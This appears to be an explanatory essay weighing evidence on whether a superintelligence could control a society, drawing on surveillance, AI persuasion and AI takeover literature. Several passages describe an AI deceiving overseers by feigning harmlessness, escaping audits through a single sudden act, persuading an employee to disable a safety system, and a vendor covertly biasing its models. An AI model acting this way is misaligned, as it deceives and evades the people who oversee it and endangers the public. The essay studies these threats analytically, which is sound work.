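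It is harder to find out whether the technology reduces unrest. Governments buy it where they expect trouble, so places with more of it might have more protests even if it works. To avoid this problem, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest but is outside governments' control. If, for example, a certain kind of weather usually brought three extra protests to a prefecture with little facial recognition but only one to a prefecture with a lot, the technology would be a plausible reason for the difference. They found that weather that favoured unrest had a smaller effect where public security agencies had already built up more AI. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference, which suggests that the effect did not arise just because places with more security AI were richer or more modern.

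The purchases also improved the technology. Within two years of its first contract with a prefecture that had recently had high unrest, a company was producing 48.6 percent more software, including programs for ordinary commercial customers. A ruler who buys surveillance technology may therefore have better versions to buy later.

The authors don't claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI, and their data end in 2020, before governments could use today's language models to read and summarise millions of messages. There is some evidence that officials want to do this. In February 2025 OpenAI said that it had banned accounts whose users had asked ChatGPT to help debug a program for monitoring social media, apparently to report on protests in Western countries to Chinese security services. This shows that somebody was building such a program, but not that it worked. Georgetown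 Security Studies Review's *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* argues that AI could also weaken opposition by replacing some of people's contact with one another, which would make it harder for them to organise. This is plausible, but the article doesn't measure the effect.

### What frightened people report

A camera at a protest records who came, but not who stayed at home and sympathised. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, argue that AI could therefore make autocrats understand their societies less well. Their reasoning is roughly this:

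1. Every government needs feedback about whether its policies work.
2. Democracies get much of it from elections, the press and open opposition.
3. Autocrats who punish criticism lose this feedback. Citizens keep quiet, and officials report what their superiors want to hear.
4. A program that learns from the resulting records will repeat their errors and make them look objective.
5. Policies based on the program will produce more records with the same errors.
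6. So an autocrat who relies more on such programs may make worse decisions.

They give two examples from China of the third step. When the coronavirus appeared in Wuhan, local officials punished the doctor who first reported it. Until important political meetings had ended, they also kept announcing that there were no new cases. During a campaign against rural poverty, some officials moved people from their homes into city apartments to improve the statistics, and some of those people became poor again.

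To see how the fifth step works, suppose that two districts have the same number of dissidents, but the police send six patrols to the northern one and four to the southern one. If each patrol arrests ten people a month, there will be 60 arrests in the north and 40 in the south. A program that treats arrests as a measure of dissent will estimate that dissent is 50 percent higher in the north and recommend the same patrols next month. Each month's records will then seem to confirm the estimate. The police could discover the mistake by sending patrols out at random for a few weeks, but someone would have to suspect it first.

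This is consistent with the findings on facial recognition, because Farrell and colleagues accept that mass surveillance could work in the short term. A government can get better at stopping protests even as it becomes less able to find out why people want to protest.

In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 employees and nearly twice as many informants in a country of about 16 million people, yet the government collapsed within months. The economist Timur Kuran explained that the collapse was a surprise because people had hidden their opinions from one another as well as from the police, so nobody knew how many would join a protest once others had started.

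The sociologist Mark Granovetter had already shown how much this can matter. Imagine a crowd of a hundred people. The first will start shouting whatever happens, the second will join if one other person is shouting, the third if two are, and so on. Soon all hundred are shouting. But if the second person will join only after two others have, the first shouts alone, although the crowd is almost as angry as before. A forecaster who measured the crowd's average anger very accurately would still not know whether one person or a hundred would end up shouting.

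But a ruler might not need to know. If the police remove the first person before the shouting starts, nothing happens in either square. A ruler with fast surveillance can therefore control a society without understanding it, as long as the police catch the first people every time. If they miss someone once, the ruler may suddenly find out how many others agreed with that person.

A superintelligence would avoid some of an autocrat's problems. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a model in which repression makes losing power more dangerous for a dictator, so the dictator chooses subordinates for loyalty rather than competence and makes worse decisions. An AI that could run its ministries with copies of itself might not face this choice. It could also compare what people say with what they buy and where they go. It would still have trouble finding out how frightened people would act if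 they stopped being afraid, partly because many of them don't know themselves.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

A ruler that can change people's opinions has less reason to frighten them. Two groups of researchers led by Kobi Hackenburg ran the largest experiments on whether AI can do this. In the first set, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed politics with one of 19 language models. They rated their agreement with a political statement before and after a conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured the effect by comparing the participants' opinions with those of a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

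Chatting with GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's models, changed people's opinions 41 percent more than reading a 200-word message it had written. Larger models were also more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points on a 100-point scale for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size, but had different later training, differed by 3.5 points.

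The researchers also trained a second program to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's mind. At each turn the model wrote at least twelve replies, and the program picked the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of one small open model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly what a far larger commercial model achieved at the time. A group with little money could use the same method.

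Personalisation had little effect here, though some people fear that an AI will find the particular words that work on each individual. Giving the models information about the person they were talking to, such as their age, politics and reasons for their opinion, added only 0.43 points. Telling a model to use plenty of facts and evidence helped much more, making it 27 percent more effective than simply telling it to be persuasive. Methods such as appealing to the person's moral values did worse than the simple instruction.

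When the newer version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on information, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to be what made it persuasive, because telling another model to make up facts did not make that model more persuasive. Models that produced many claims quickly also seem to have made more mistakes.

### Debaters, canvassers and machines

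*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the second set of experiments, which compared AI with skilled people. The researchers arranged 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 British participants, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The debaters chose the issues they expected to argue best, and in most groups the most persuasive could win up to £1,000.

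| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect on opinions (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | The issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion contest | About 13 earlier conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
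| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Another 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made 54 percent more factual claims, but their persuasiveness improved too little to rule out chance. No individual persuader did reliably better than the AI.

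The AI's main advantage was probably speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limits also reduced its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, whether or not the claims were true. People were also bad at noticing when their partner made false claims.

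So the AI won by producing more text, not by understanding people better than the debaters did. A superintelligence might also understand people better, but these experiments don't show how much that would add.

### Whether people acted against their own interest

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interest. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, describes their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already false or soon to be. The experiments don't yet establish this for persuasion, because most measured opinions about government policy, and people lose nothing by changing such an opinion in a survey.

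The last experiment came closer, because it involved money. Participants talked to an AI or to a canvasser from a company that had raised money for the charity Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by about 21 pence. This is a large difference in behaviour, and it counts against any general belief that trained people will remain more persuasive than AI. But the people who gave more may have been doing what they wanted with the money.

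To test the prediction properly, researchers would need to have an AI and an experienced salesperson each try to persuade people to do something they would later regret, such as buying insurance they don't need. The researchers could refund the money afterwards. Swindlers already show that some people can be persuaded to act against their interests, so the open question is how many more people an AI could persuade, and how much more it could get them to give up.

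### The case for small effects

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than most of us think. If listeners usually lost by believing what others told them, they would have stopped listening long ago. He thinks people therefore evolved to compare messages with what they already believe, and to consider who is speaking and why. One of his examples is Nazi radio propaganda, which increased hostility to Jews mainly in places where antisemitism was already common, and may have reduced it elsewhere. He also thinks many of the false beliefs people do hold have little effect on how they act.

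The experiments with AI fit this view only partly. People could hardly tell true claims from false ones, which suggests their defences are weak when they know little about a subject. But the AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue. And participants had little reason to be careful, because nothing in their lives depended on the answer.

Research on real campaigns has mostly found small effects. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) ran 59 experiments with political advertisements from an American presidential campaign. Watching an advertisement changed people's opinion of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and the effect was similar for different audiences and kinds of advertisement. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments and concluded that campaign contact and advertising have,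 on average, no effect on whom Americans vote for in general elections. They did find effects in primaries and ballot measures, where people can't just follow their party. Our city's referendum may therefore be easier to influence than a general election.

The effects of AI conversations also fade. In the first set of experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026 the researchers again contacted participants from the second set, between five and ten months after most of them had talked about politics. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. People who had talked about Save the Children got a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much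 of it they donated.

The researchers don't know whether repeated conversations would make the effects last. A superintelligence that talked to people every day might keep renewing its influence, or people might get used to its arguments and stop listening.

### Reaching people, and rivals who reach them too

The experiments paid people to have these conversations. A campaign would have to get voters to talk to it for nothing. Suppose that the yes campaign in our city gets 300,000 of the million voters to chat with an AI for 14 minutes each. Human canvassers would need 70,000 hours for this, but an AI could have all the conversations on one evening. Suppose also, very roughly, that each point on the opinion scale is worth one vote in a hundred among the people it talks to:

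| Voters who take part | Gain if they vote at once | Gain if they vote some months later |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 3.9 points | 0.6 points |
| 5 percent | 0.6 points | 0.1 points |

A gain of 3.9 points would decide many referendums, but hardly any are close enough for a gain of 0.1 to change the result. So how many people agree to talk to the AI, and when they talk to it, matters more than small differences in how well it argues.

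Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports from 2026 that some political campaigns and secret influence operations already use AI to exchange text messages with voters. They point out that an AI can only persuade people it can reach, and that messaging services may start checking senders more strictly.

In all of these experiments, each participant heard from only one side. In a real referendum, the no campaign would have an AI as well. The closest evidence is from 2007, when the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman found that when people heard strong arguments from both sides, the effects largely cancelled out and people's opinions stayed close to their existing values. If that also happens with AI, two equally good systems will mostly cancel out each other's effects, but a system that is far better than its rival would keep some advantage. If effects simply subtract, the AI's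 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters suggests how large that advantage might be against a well-prepared human opponent, at least on the day of the conversation.

Both campaigns might also rent their AI from the same company. That company could give one campaign an advantage by making its models refuse to argue for the other, or argue less persuasively for it. If the difference in persuasiveness were small, the campaigns might not notice.

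### Averages and particular people

A political campaign can succeed by persuading any large enough group of voters. Other plans depend on particular people, such as the judge who will hear a case or the engineer who can close a bridge.

Among participants who had disagreed with a statement before talking to the AI, 48 percent agreed with it afterwards. Human persuaders managed between 24 and 34 percent. Imagine that a superintelligence could get people to do something with the same success rate of 48 percent, although acts are usually harder to obtain than opinions, and that each person decides independently. Its chances would then depend on what its plan required:

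| What the plan requires | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Any 400 people out of 1,000 | Almost certain |
| One particular person | 48 percent |
| All of ten particular people | About 1 in 1,500 |
| At least one of ten particular people | 99.9 percent |

Persuasive skill that is enough for a mass campaign is almost useless for a plan that needs ten officials to cooperate. A ruler who needs particular people to cooperate usually pays or threatens them. Surveillance is more useful for this than a good argument, because it shows the ruler whether they have obeyed.

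The last row is more worrying. If any one of ten employees can open a vault or switch off a safety system, a persuader needs to convince only one of them. Requiring two to agree would lower its chance of success only from 99.9 to about 98.5 percent, so the rule would have to require agreement from many more employees, or from people the persuader couldn't reach. These figures also assume that nobody who refuses warns the others.

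## How much control would be enough for dominance

People who ask whether a superintelligence could control society may have very different amounts of control in mind, and some amounts require far less understanding of society than others. For example, a superintelligence that persuades one employee to switch off a safety system can do a city great harm, but it doesn't yet control the city.

### Five degrees of control

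| Degree | Example in our city | What the controller has to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption | Cutting off the electricity for a week | A few weak points |
| Victory in a contest | Taking command of the police and the banks from the city council | What its opponents can do, and how to answer it |
| Blocking | Making sure that nobody builds a rival AI | What the preparations would look like |
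| Setting a direction | Doubling the city's income in twenty years | What its main decisions will cause over many years |
| Detailed administration | Choosing everyone's meals, jobs and journeys | Most of what the residents know and want |

A controller can be able to overthrow a government without being able to direct the society it governed. In 2003 an American-led army defeated the Iraqi government in about three weeks, but for years afterwards the occupiers could not steer the country where they wanted, partly because they understood it poorly.

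A controller is dominant if nobody else can stop it from achieving its most important goals. To do this, it must win contests and block new rivals. It needs to administer society in detail only if its goals are detailed.

Hayek and Szabo argued mainly about detailed administration. Yudkowsky and Soares, and Nick Bostrom before them, write mostly about winning a contest. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman ask in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) how long a controller that had already won could block changes. So an argument that refutes one of these writers may not refute the others.

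### Planning years ahead

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, discuss victory and the setting of a direction. They accept that AI will surpass people in many technical and creative fields, but doubt that it will take power by planning further ahead than people can. They call a goal long-term if reaching it takes planning over years and across many people, like a company's strategy for the next decade. Designing a bridge is short-term in their sense, because engineers can judge the design before anyone builds it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

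1. To take control, an AI would have to be more powerful than the people of its own time, who will have AI tools too.
2. It would therefore need a large advantage over people who use AIs that have only short-term goals.
3. The further ahead anyone plans, the less extra intelligence helps, because events become unpredictable.
4. Developers can train AI much more easily on short tasks with clear results.
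5. So most of AI's power will come from systems with short-term goals, which people can use.
6. So an AI with long-term goals would probably have no large advantage over people with such tools.

The claim about unpredictability relies on chaos, in which small errors in a forecast grow exponentially. If errors in forecasts of a city's politics doubled every month, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecasts by only about ten months, which isn't much for a ten-year plan.

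Late rewards make training difficult. Suppose a program learns by trying actions, each with a 1 percent chance of leading to a dead end. It will complete a 100-step task in 37 percent of its attempts, but a 1,000-step task only about once in 23,000 attempts. A chess program can play millions of games and return to any position to try another move, but nobody can rerun ten years of a company's history.

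Barak and Edelman imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and one run entirely by AI. An AI adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the board could check whether the share had grown. An AI chief executive might follow a plan like a queen sacrifice in chess, which makes sense only given a huge tree of possible replies. The board would have to trust it blindly for years. Barak and Edelman doubt that boards would do this, or that such plans often work outside a game.

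They also think people could make use of much of a long-term AI's skill, because checking a solution is usually easier than finding it. This holds for a bridge design, but less so for a ten-year strategy, which the board in their example would have to take on trust.

One of the essay's footnotes contains evidence to the contrary. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and a chess program consistently beat programs playing alone. There seem to have been no major tournaments for such teams since AlphaZero appeared, and Barak and Edelman presume this is because the person would no longer add anything. If management followed the same pattern as chess, a human chief executive with excellent AI tools would eventually do worse than the tools alone.

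### Doctors, mayors and chief executives

Barak and Edelman cite Swedish data as evidence that leaders don't need exceptional intelligence. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) linked the Swedish army's tests of young men, mostly aged 18, to their later careers. A written test measured cognitive ability on a scale from 1 to 9. Psychologists interviewed the men who scored at least 5 and rated how well they would lead, also from 1 to 9.

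| Occupation | Cognitive score | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | 6.1 |

Doctors scored higher on the written test than the heads of large firms, who earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent on such tests. The heads of large firms clearly didn't, because they averaged less than 9, and a group from the top 0.1 percent would have averaged 9.

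This is weak evidence about intelligence far beyond the human range. Barak and Edelman leave out the leadership scores, on which the heads of large firms did best. Among chief executives, cognitive scores also rise with firm size, as one would expect if intelligence helped. But the data don't measure how well the executives ran their firms, so the pattern could also mean that boards like clever candidates.

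Selection can also hide the value of intelligence. Suppose that success as a leader depends equally on sixteen unrelated qualities, including intelligence, and that the best person in every thousand gets the job. People in the top 0.1 percent overall are on average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean. But each quality contributes only a sixteenth of the variance, so their average intelligence is 3.4/√16, or about 0.85, standard deviations above the mean. That happens to match the figure Barak and Edelman give for the heads of large firms. Someone looking only at the leaders' test scores could conclude that intelligence is unimportant, even though in this example it matters as much as any other quality.

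In the same example, a candidate ten standard deviations above the mean in intelligence and average in everything else would have a total score 10/√16, or 2.5, standard deviations above the mean. That is higher than the scores of more than 99 percent of people but lower than the typical leader's. A superintelligence would presumably be far above average in most of the other qualities too, so we can't use the Swedish scores to predict how it would do.

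### Short plans that add up

One reader commented on Barak and Edelman's essay that an AI needs only one long-term strategy that gives it a large advantage, so Barak and Edelman would have to rule out every such strategy. This would be a fair objection to a claim that such an advantage is impossible, but the essay claims only that it is unlikely. An AI would also have to recognise the winning strategy before seeing it work.

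Another reader objected that scientists also plan over the long term. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a possible proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof, while many executives think mainly about the next quarter. If so, comparing doctors with executives doesn't separate short-term from long-term work, and AI that does science well may already be planning over long periods.

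Other readers thought that an AI would not need long-term plans. Suppose two firms start out equal, but one makes slightly better decisions and gains 1 percent on its rival each month. After ten years it will be 3.3 times as large, even if neither firm ever looked more than a month ahead. An AI might likewise gain power by breaking into computers, earning money and buying more computers, without deciding on each step until it got there.

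Barak and Edelman would argue that a superintelligence's human rivals could use AI for the same short-term tasks. Whether that would be enough depends on who has the better tools and how much time people lose checking what their tools do. If the superintelligence kept its best methods secret, or decided in a second what a human board decides in a week, its rivals could fall behind even with good tools.

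AI systems can also complete much longer tasks alone than they could in 2022. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need for it, and estimates the length at which an AI fails half the time. Its estimate in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) was at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, though it considers figures above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that this length had been doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, it would reach 2,000 hours, or a working year, in a little over two years.

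The measured task lengths are still hours, not years, and the tasks are mostly software work that a program can grade. A programming project that would take a person 2,000 hours is also quite different from a plan for our city that takes ten years because residents, rivals and lawmakers respond to each step. An AI could become very good at long programming projects without anyone knowing how well it could carry out a plan like that.

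### General and specialised machines

Barak and Edelman's argument assumes that people can get strong tools without building a strong general agent. Szabo went further in "The Singularity" (2011), arguing that because a modern economy works through extreme specialisation, specialised machines would easily outcompete a general intelligence, if one could exist at all. The writer Kevin Kelly makes a similar argument in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his blog The Technium. He compares a general mind to a Swiss army knife, which does many jobs fairly well and none very well.

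The record since then is mixed, but it counts against the strong version of the claim. In 2024, two specialised Google DeepMind programs together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard. Centaur, which predicted people's choices better than specialised psychological models, also started as a general language model. But chess programs still play much better than language models, and AlphaFold is a specialised system.

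A general system doesn't have to beat specialised ones, because it can use them, as a person uses a calculator. Specialisation then helps whoever can choose and combine the tools best. A program that routes lorries won't take over a city by itself, but a general system with access to such programs, and to the people who run them, would have much of what it needed to do so.

Szabo's better argument was that a program that learns by trial and error can learn about the real world only as far as its simulation is accurate, and that most simulations are badly incomplete. Language models avoided part of this problem by learning from text. But text records what people did and said, and nobody has an accurate simulated society in which a machine could practise governing.

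### Superpowers

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists six abilities that an AI might use to take control of the world. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a summary written for an online reading group, they are:

- improving its own intelligence
- strategizing, which means achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition
- social manipulation
- hacking
- technological research
- earning money

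Bostrom calls an ability a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. By this definition, an AI with the strategizing superpower could outplan all its human opponents even if they cooperated, but the definition doesn't show that anyone could build such an AI. Bostrom thinks that an AI with only some of these abilities might use them to acquire others. In his takeover scenario, the AI first improves itself, then plans in secret while pretending to be harmless, and finally carries out its plan openly.

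Barak and Edelman reply that hacking, research and earning money are the work of engineers, scientists and middle managers, who don't usually rule countries. But engineers normally work for someone else and obey the law, and an AI might do neither. Barak and Edelman are also sceptical about social manipulation, because being cleverer than a dog doesn't help a person much in persuading it to give up a bone. Experiments have since found that AI changes people's opinions more than skilled human persuaders do, but the effects fade, and they fall far short of making AI more persuasive than everyone else combined.

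The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to Bostrom's view that a large gain in intelligence brings a large gain in power. Bostrom had pointed out that people became far more powerful than other animals after a fairly small increase in brain size. Davis replied, in a passage that *Superintelligence 8* quotes, that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. Elephants are presumably cleverer than mice but don't rule them, and the same might be true of a superintelligence and us.

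Much of people's power comes from accumulating knowledge over many generations, which elephants can't do. This weakens the inference from brain size to power, but it doesn't protect people much from an AI. As Barak and Edelman point out, Newton achieved more than Archimedes partly because he could build on more of other people's work. An AI trained on most of what people have written can build on even more.

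### Foreseeing who will win

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it can be easy to predict who will win a contest even when nobody can predict how. An amateur playing the chess program Stockfish can't predict its moves, because that would require being able to play as well as Stockfish, but anyone can predict that Stockfish will win. They think humanity would lose to a superintelligence in the same way, so critics who ask exactly how it would win are asking for the wrong kind of forecast.

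The logic is sound, because the winner is a coarse-grained fact about the game. But people can predict that Stockfish will win only because they have seen the results of many games and know that both sides start with equal forces and that skill nearly always decides the result. A strong player can beat Stockfish if it starts without its queen, and extra skill makes no difference between two good players of noughts and crosses.

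None of these three conditions is certain to hold in a contest for control of a society. No one has yet competed against a superintelligence. It would start with no army or power stations of its own, although it might wait to act until people had given it access to many. How much skill matters probably depends on the goal, since blacking out a city takes far less foresight than making it rich.

Unlike a losing chess player, people can also change the rules. A reader of *Superintelligence 8* worried that an AI might gain dangerous power by making trillions on the stock market. Another replied that governments would first close the electronic exchanges and make buyers sign for their shares on paper, in person. Governments can often make such changes if they notice the danger in time and agree with one another. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect a superintelligence to anticipate this and avoid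 alarming anyone until it was too late.

### What thinking can't hurry

Even some people who expect a great deal from AI think that intelligence has limited effects by itself. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, listed five limits in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Each has a counterpart in our city:

| Limit | Example |
|---|---|
| The outside world has its own speed | A new bridge takes years to build |
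| Some data don't exist yet | Nobody has tried the new school curriculum |
| Some systems are chaotic or very complex | Traffic a day ahead |
| Laws, habits and people's consent restrict what anyone can do | Residents refuse to move house |
| Physical laws are absolute | A lorry needs a certain amount of fuel |

In estimating how much good AI could do, Amodei expected it to bring 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years, despite limits such as slow experiments. He thought AI would gradually find ways around most of these limits, for example by designing faster experiments, but not around physical laws. Kelly also rejects the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back, which he calls "thinkism." He argues in The Technium that nobody could work out how the body ages just by reading everything published, because scientists haven't yet done the necessary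 experiments.

These limits slow a controller that wants to improve a society much more than one that wants to damage it. The results of the new curriculum would take decades to appear, but the results of closing the main bridge would be clear the same day. A hostile AI could also ignore people's consent, except where it still needed their help.

Narayanan and Kapoor base their general argument in *AI as Normal Technology* on the difference between intelligence and power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. They argue that humans have become powerful mainly through technology, and that AI adds to that technology. An AI gets power when people give it access to machines, money or decisions, so people can limit its power without making it less intelligent. They recommend methods that engineers already use, such as audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and giving each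 system only the access it needs. They expect organisations to adopt AI slowly where mistakes would be dangerous.

An audit can be effective even if it covers only a small share of decisions. Suppose people in our city check a random 1 percent of what an AI does and recognise misconduct when they see it. If the AI's plan takes 500 forbidden acts, the chance that the audit misses them all is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1 percent. If the plan takes a single act, the chance that the audit misses it is 99 percent. Such audits therefore protect much better against a slow takeover than against a sudden one, and the most dangerous single acts need a person's approval every time.

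The case depends on people keeping their limits on AI in place even when doing so puts them at a disadvantage. A bank that lets its AI move money without a human signature will be faster than its rivals, and so will an army that lets its AI fire weapons without human approval. Narayanan and Kapoor count on regulation to prevent this. If regulation failed, people might give an AI access that it would otherwise have had to take.

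### Rule that lasts

A ruler that had won would still have to stay in power. Holden Karnofsky has argued that AI could make some societies stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, on his blog Cold Takes, he listed this among the weakest points of his case and admitted that no detailed study supported it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman later wrote a much longer argument. They assume an institution that already has uncontested military and economic power, and AI that is only about as capable as people. They claim that the institution could then pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, but they say little about how likely this is.

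A government with a 1 percent chance of falling each year has an even chance of lasting about 69 years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, its yearly risk must be below about one in 1.4 million. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of destroying civilisation beyond recovery or making people extinct. That is about one in a million per year, which is slightly too high. The paper argues that machines with nuclear power or stored energy could survive years of darkness after an asteroid strike, though people might not.

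They think that AI would remove four things that have brought down earlier governments:

- Other countries intervene. A world government would have no foreign rivals.
- Leaders grow old and die. An AI can be copied and kept unchanged.
- New technology and ways of living favour new values. The ruler would be too far ahead for this to help anyone overthrow it.
- Soldiers and police refuse to obey, or join a rebellion. Loyal AI systems would do their jobs instead.

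The institution would also have to keep its own aims from drifting. It could store many copies of them and let the majority overrule any that had changed. If each copy had a 1 percent chance of being wrong, a majority of three would be wrong about once in 3,400 cases, and a majority of five about once in 100,000. This works only if the copies go wrong independently, and the same bad argument may persuade every copy of an AI. The paper suggests restarting old copies that haven't heard the argument and asking them to judge, but it acknowledges that this may not prevent every kind of drift.

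A ruler whose power stations, factories and army all ran on loyal AI could survive without knowing what anybody thought. East Germany's government, by contrast, still needed its citizens' labour and soldiers who would obey, despite all its informants. Finnveden and colleagues say that such a ruler might have to prevent only the building of extremely destructive weapons and unauthorised settlement in space. They are less sure whether it would have to prevent cyberattacks, which could do more damage where power is centralised, and they think it might also have to suppress a few ideas or inventions.

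The paper also considers assigning an AI to watch every person. In 2022, computer chips that could perhaps match a human brain rented for about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year for each resident of our city. The price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. Another decade like that would cut the annual cost per resident to between about $300 and $15,000, not counting cameras and microphones.

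A ruler that only wants to stay in power can also forbid all inventions, so that it doesn't have to work out which ones might threaten it. The authors consider stability on Earth for millions of years especially feasible because a ruler could accept complete stagnation. A ruler that wanted a growing economy would have to judge each new technology, and one that wanted to do what some group of people would have wished would have to understand those people very well. Lasting rule therefore takes little understanding of society if the ruler has simple aims and doesn't mind what else it prevents.

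The argument assumes a ruler that has already won control and has AI systems that reliably do what it wants. Today's developers don't know how to guarantee that AI systems will do this. If they never learn, the authors expect that AI systems with aims nobody chose may end up in charge.

People who cannot overthrow their ruler can still decide a good deal for themselves. The paper points out that an institution could prevent revolutions but let people change other things by voting. A superintelligence that cared only about having no rivals could accept either result of a city referendum, unless the vote was on whether to build another AI.
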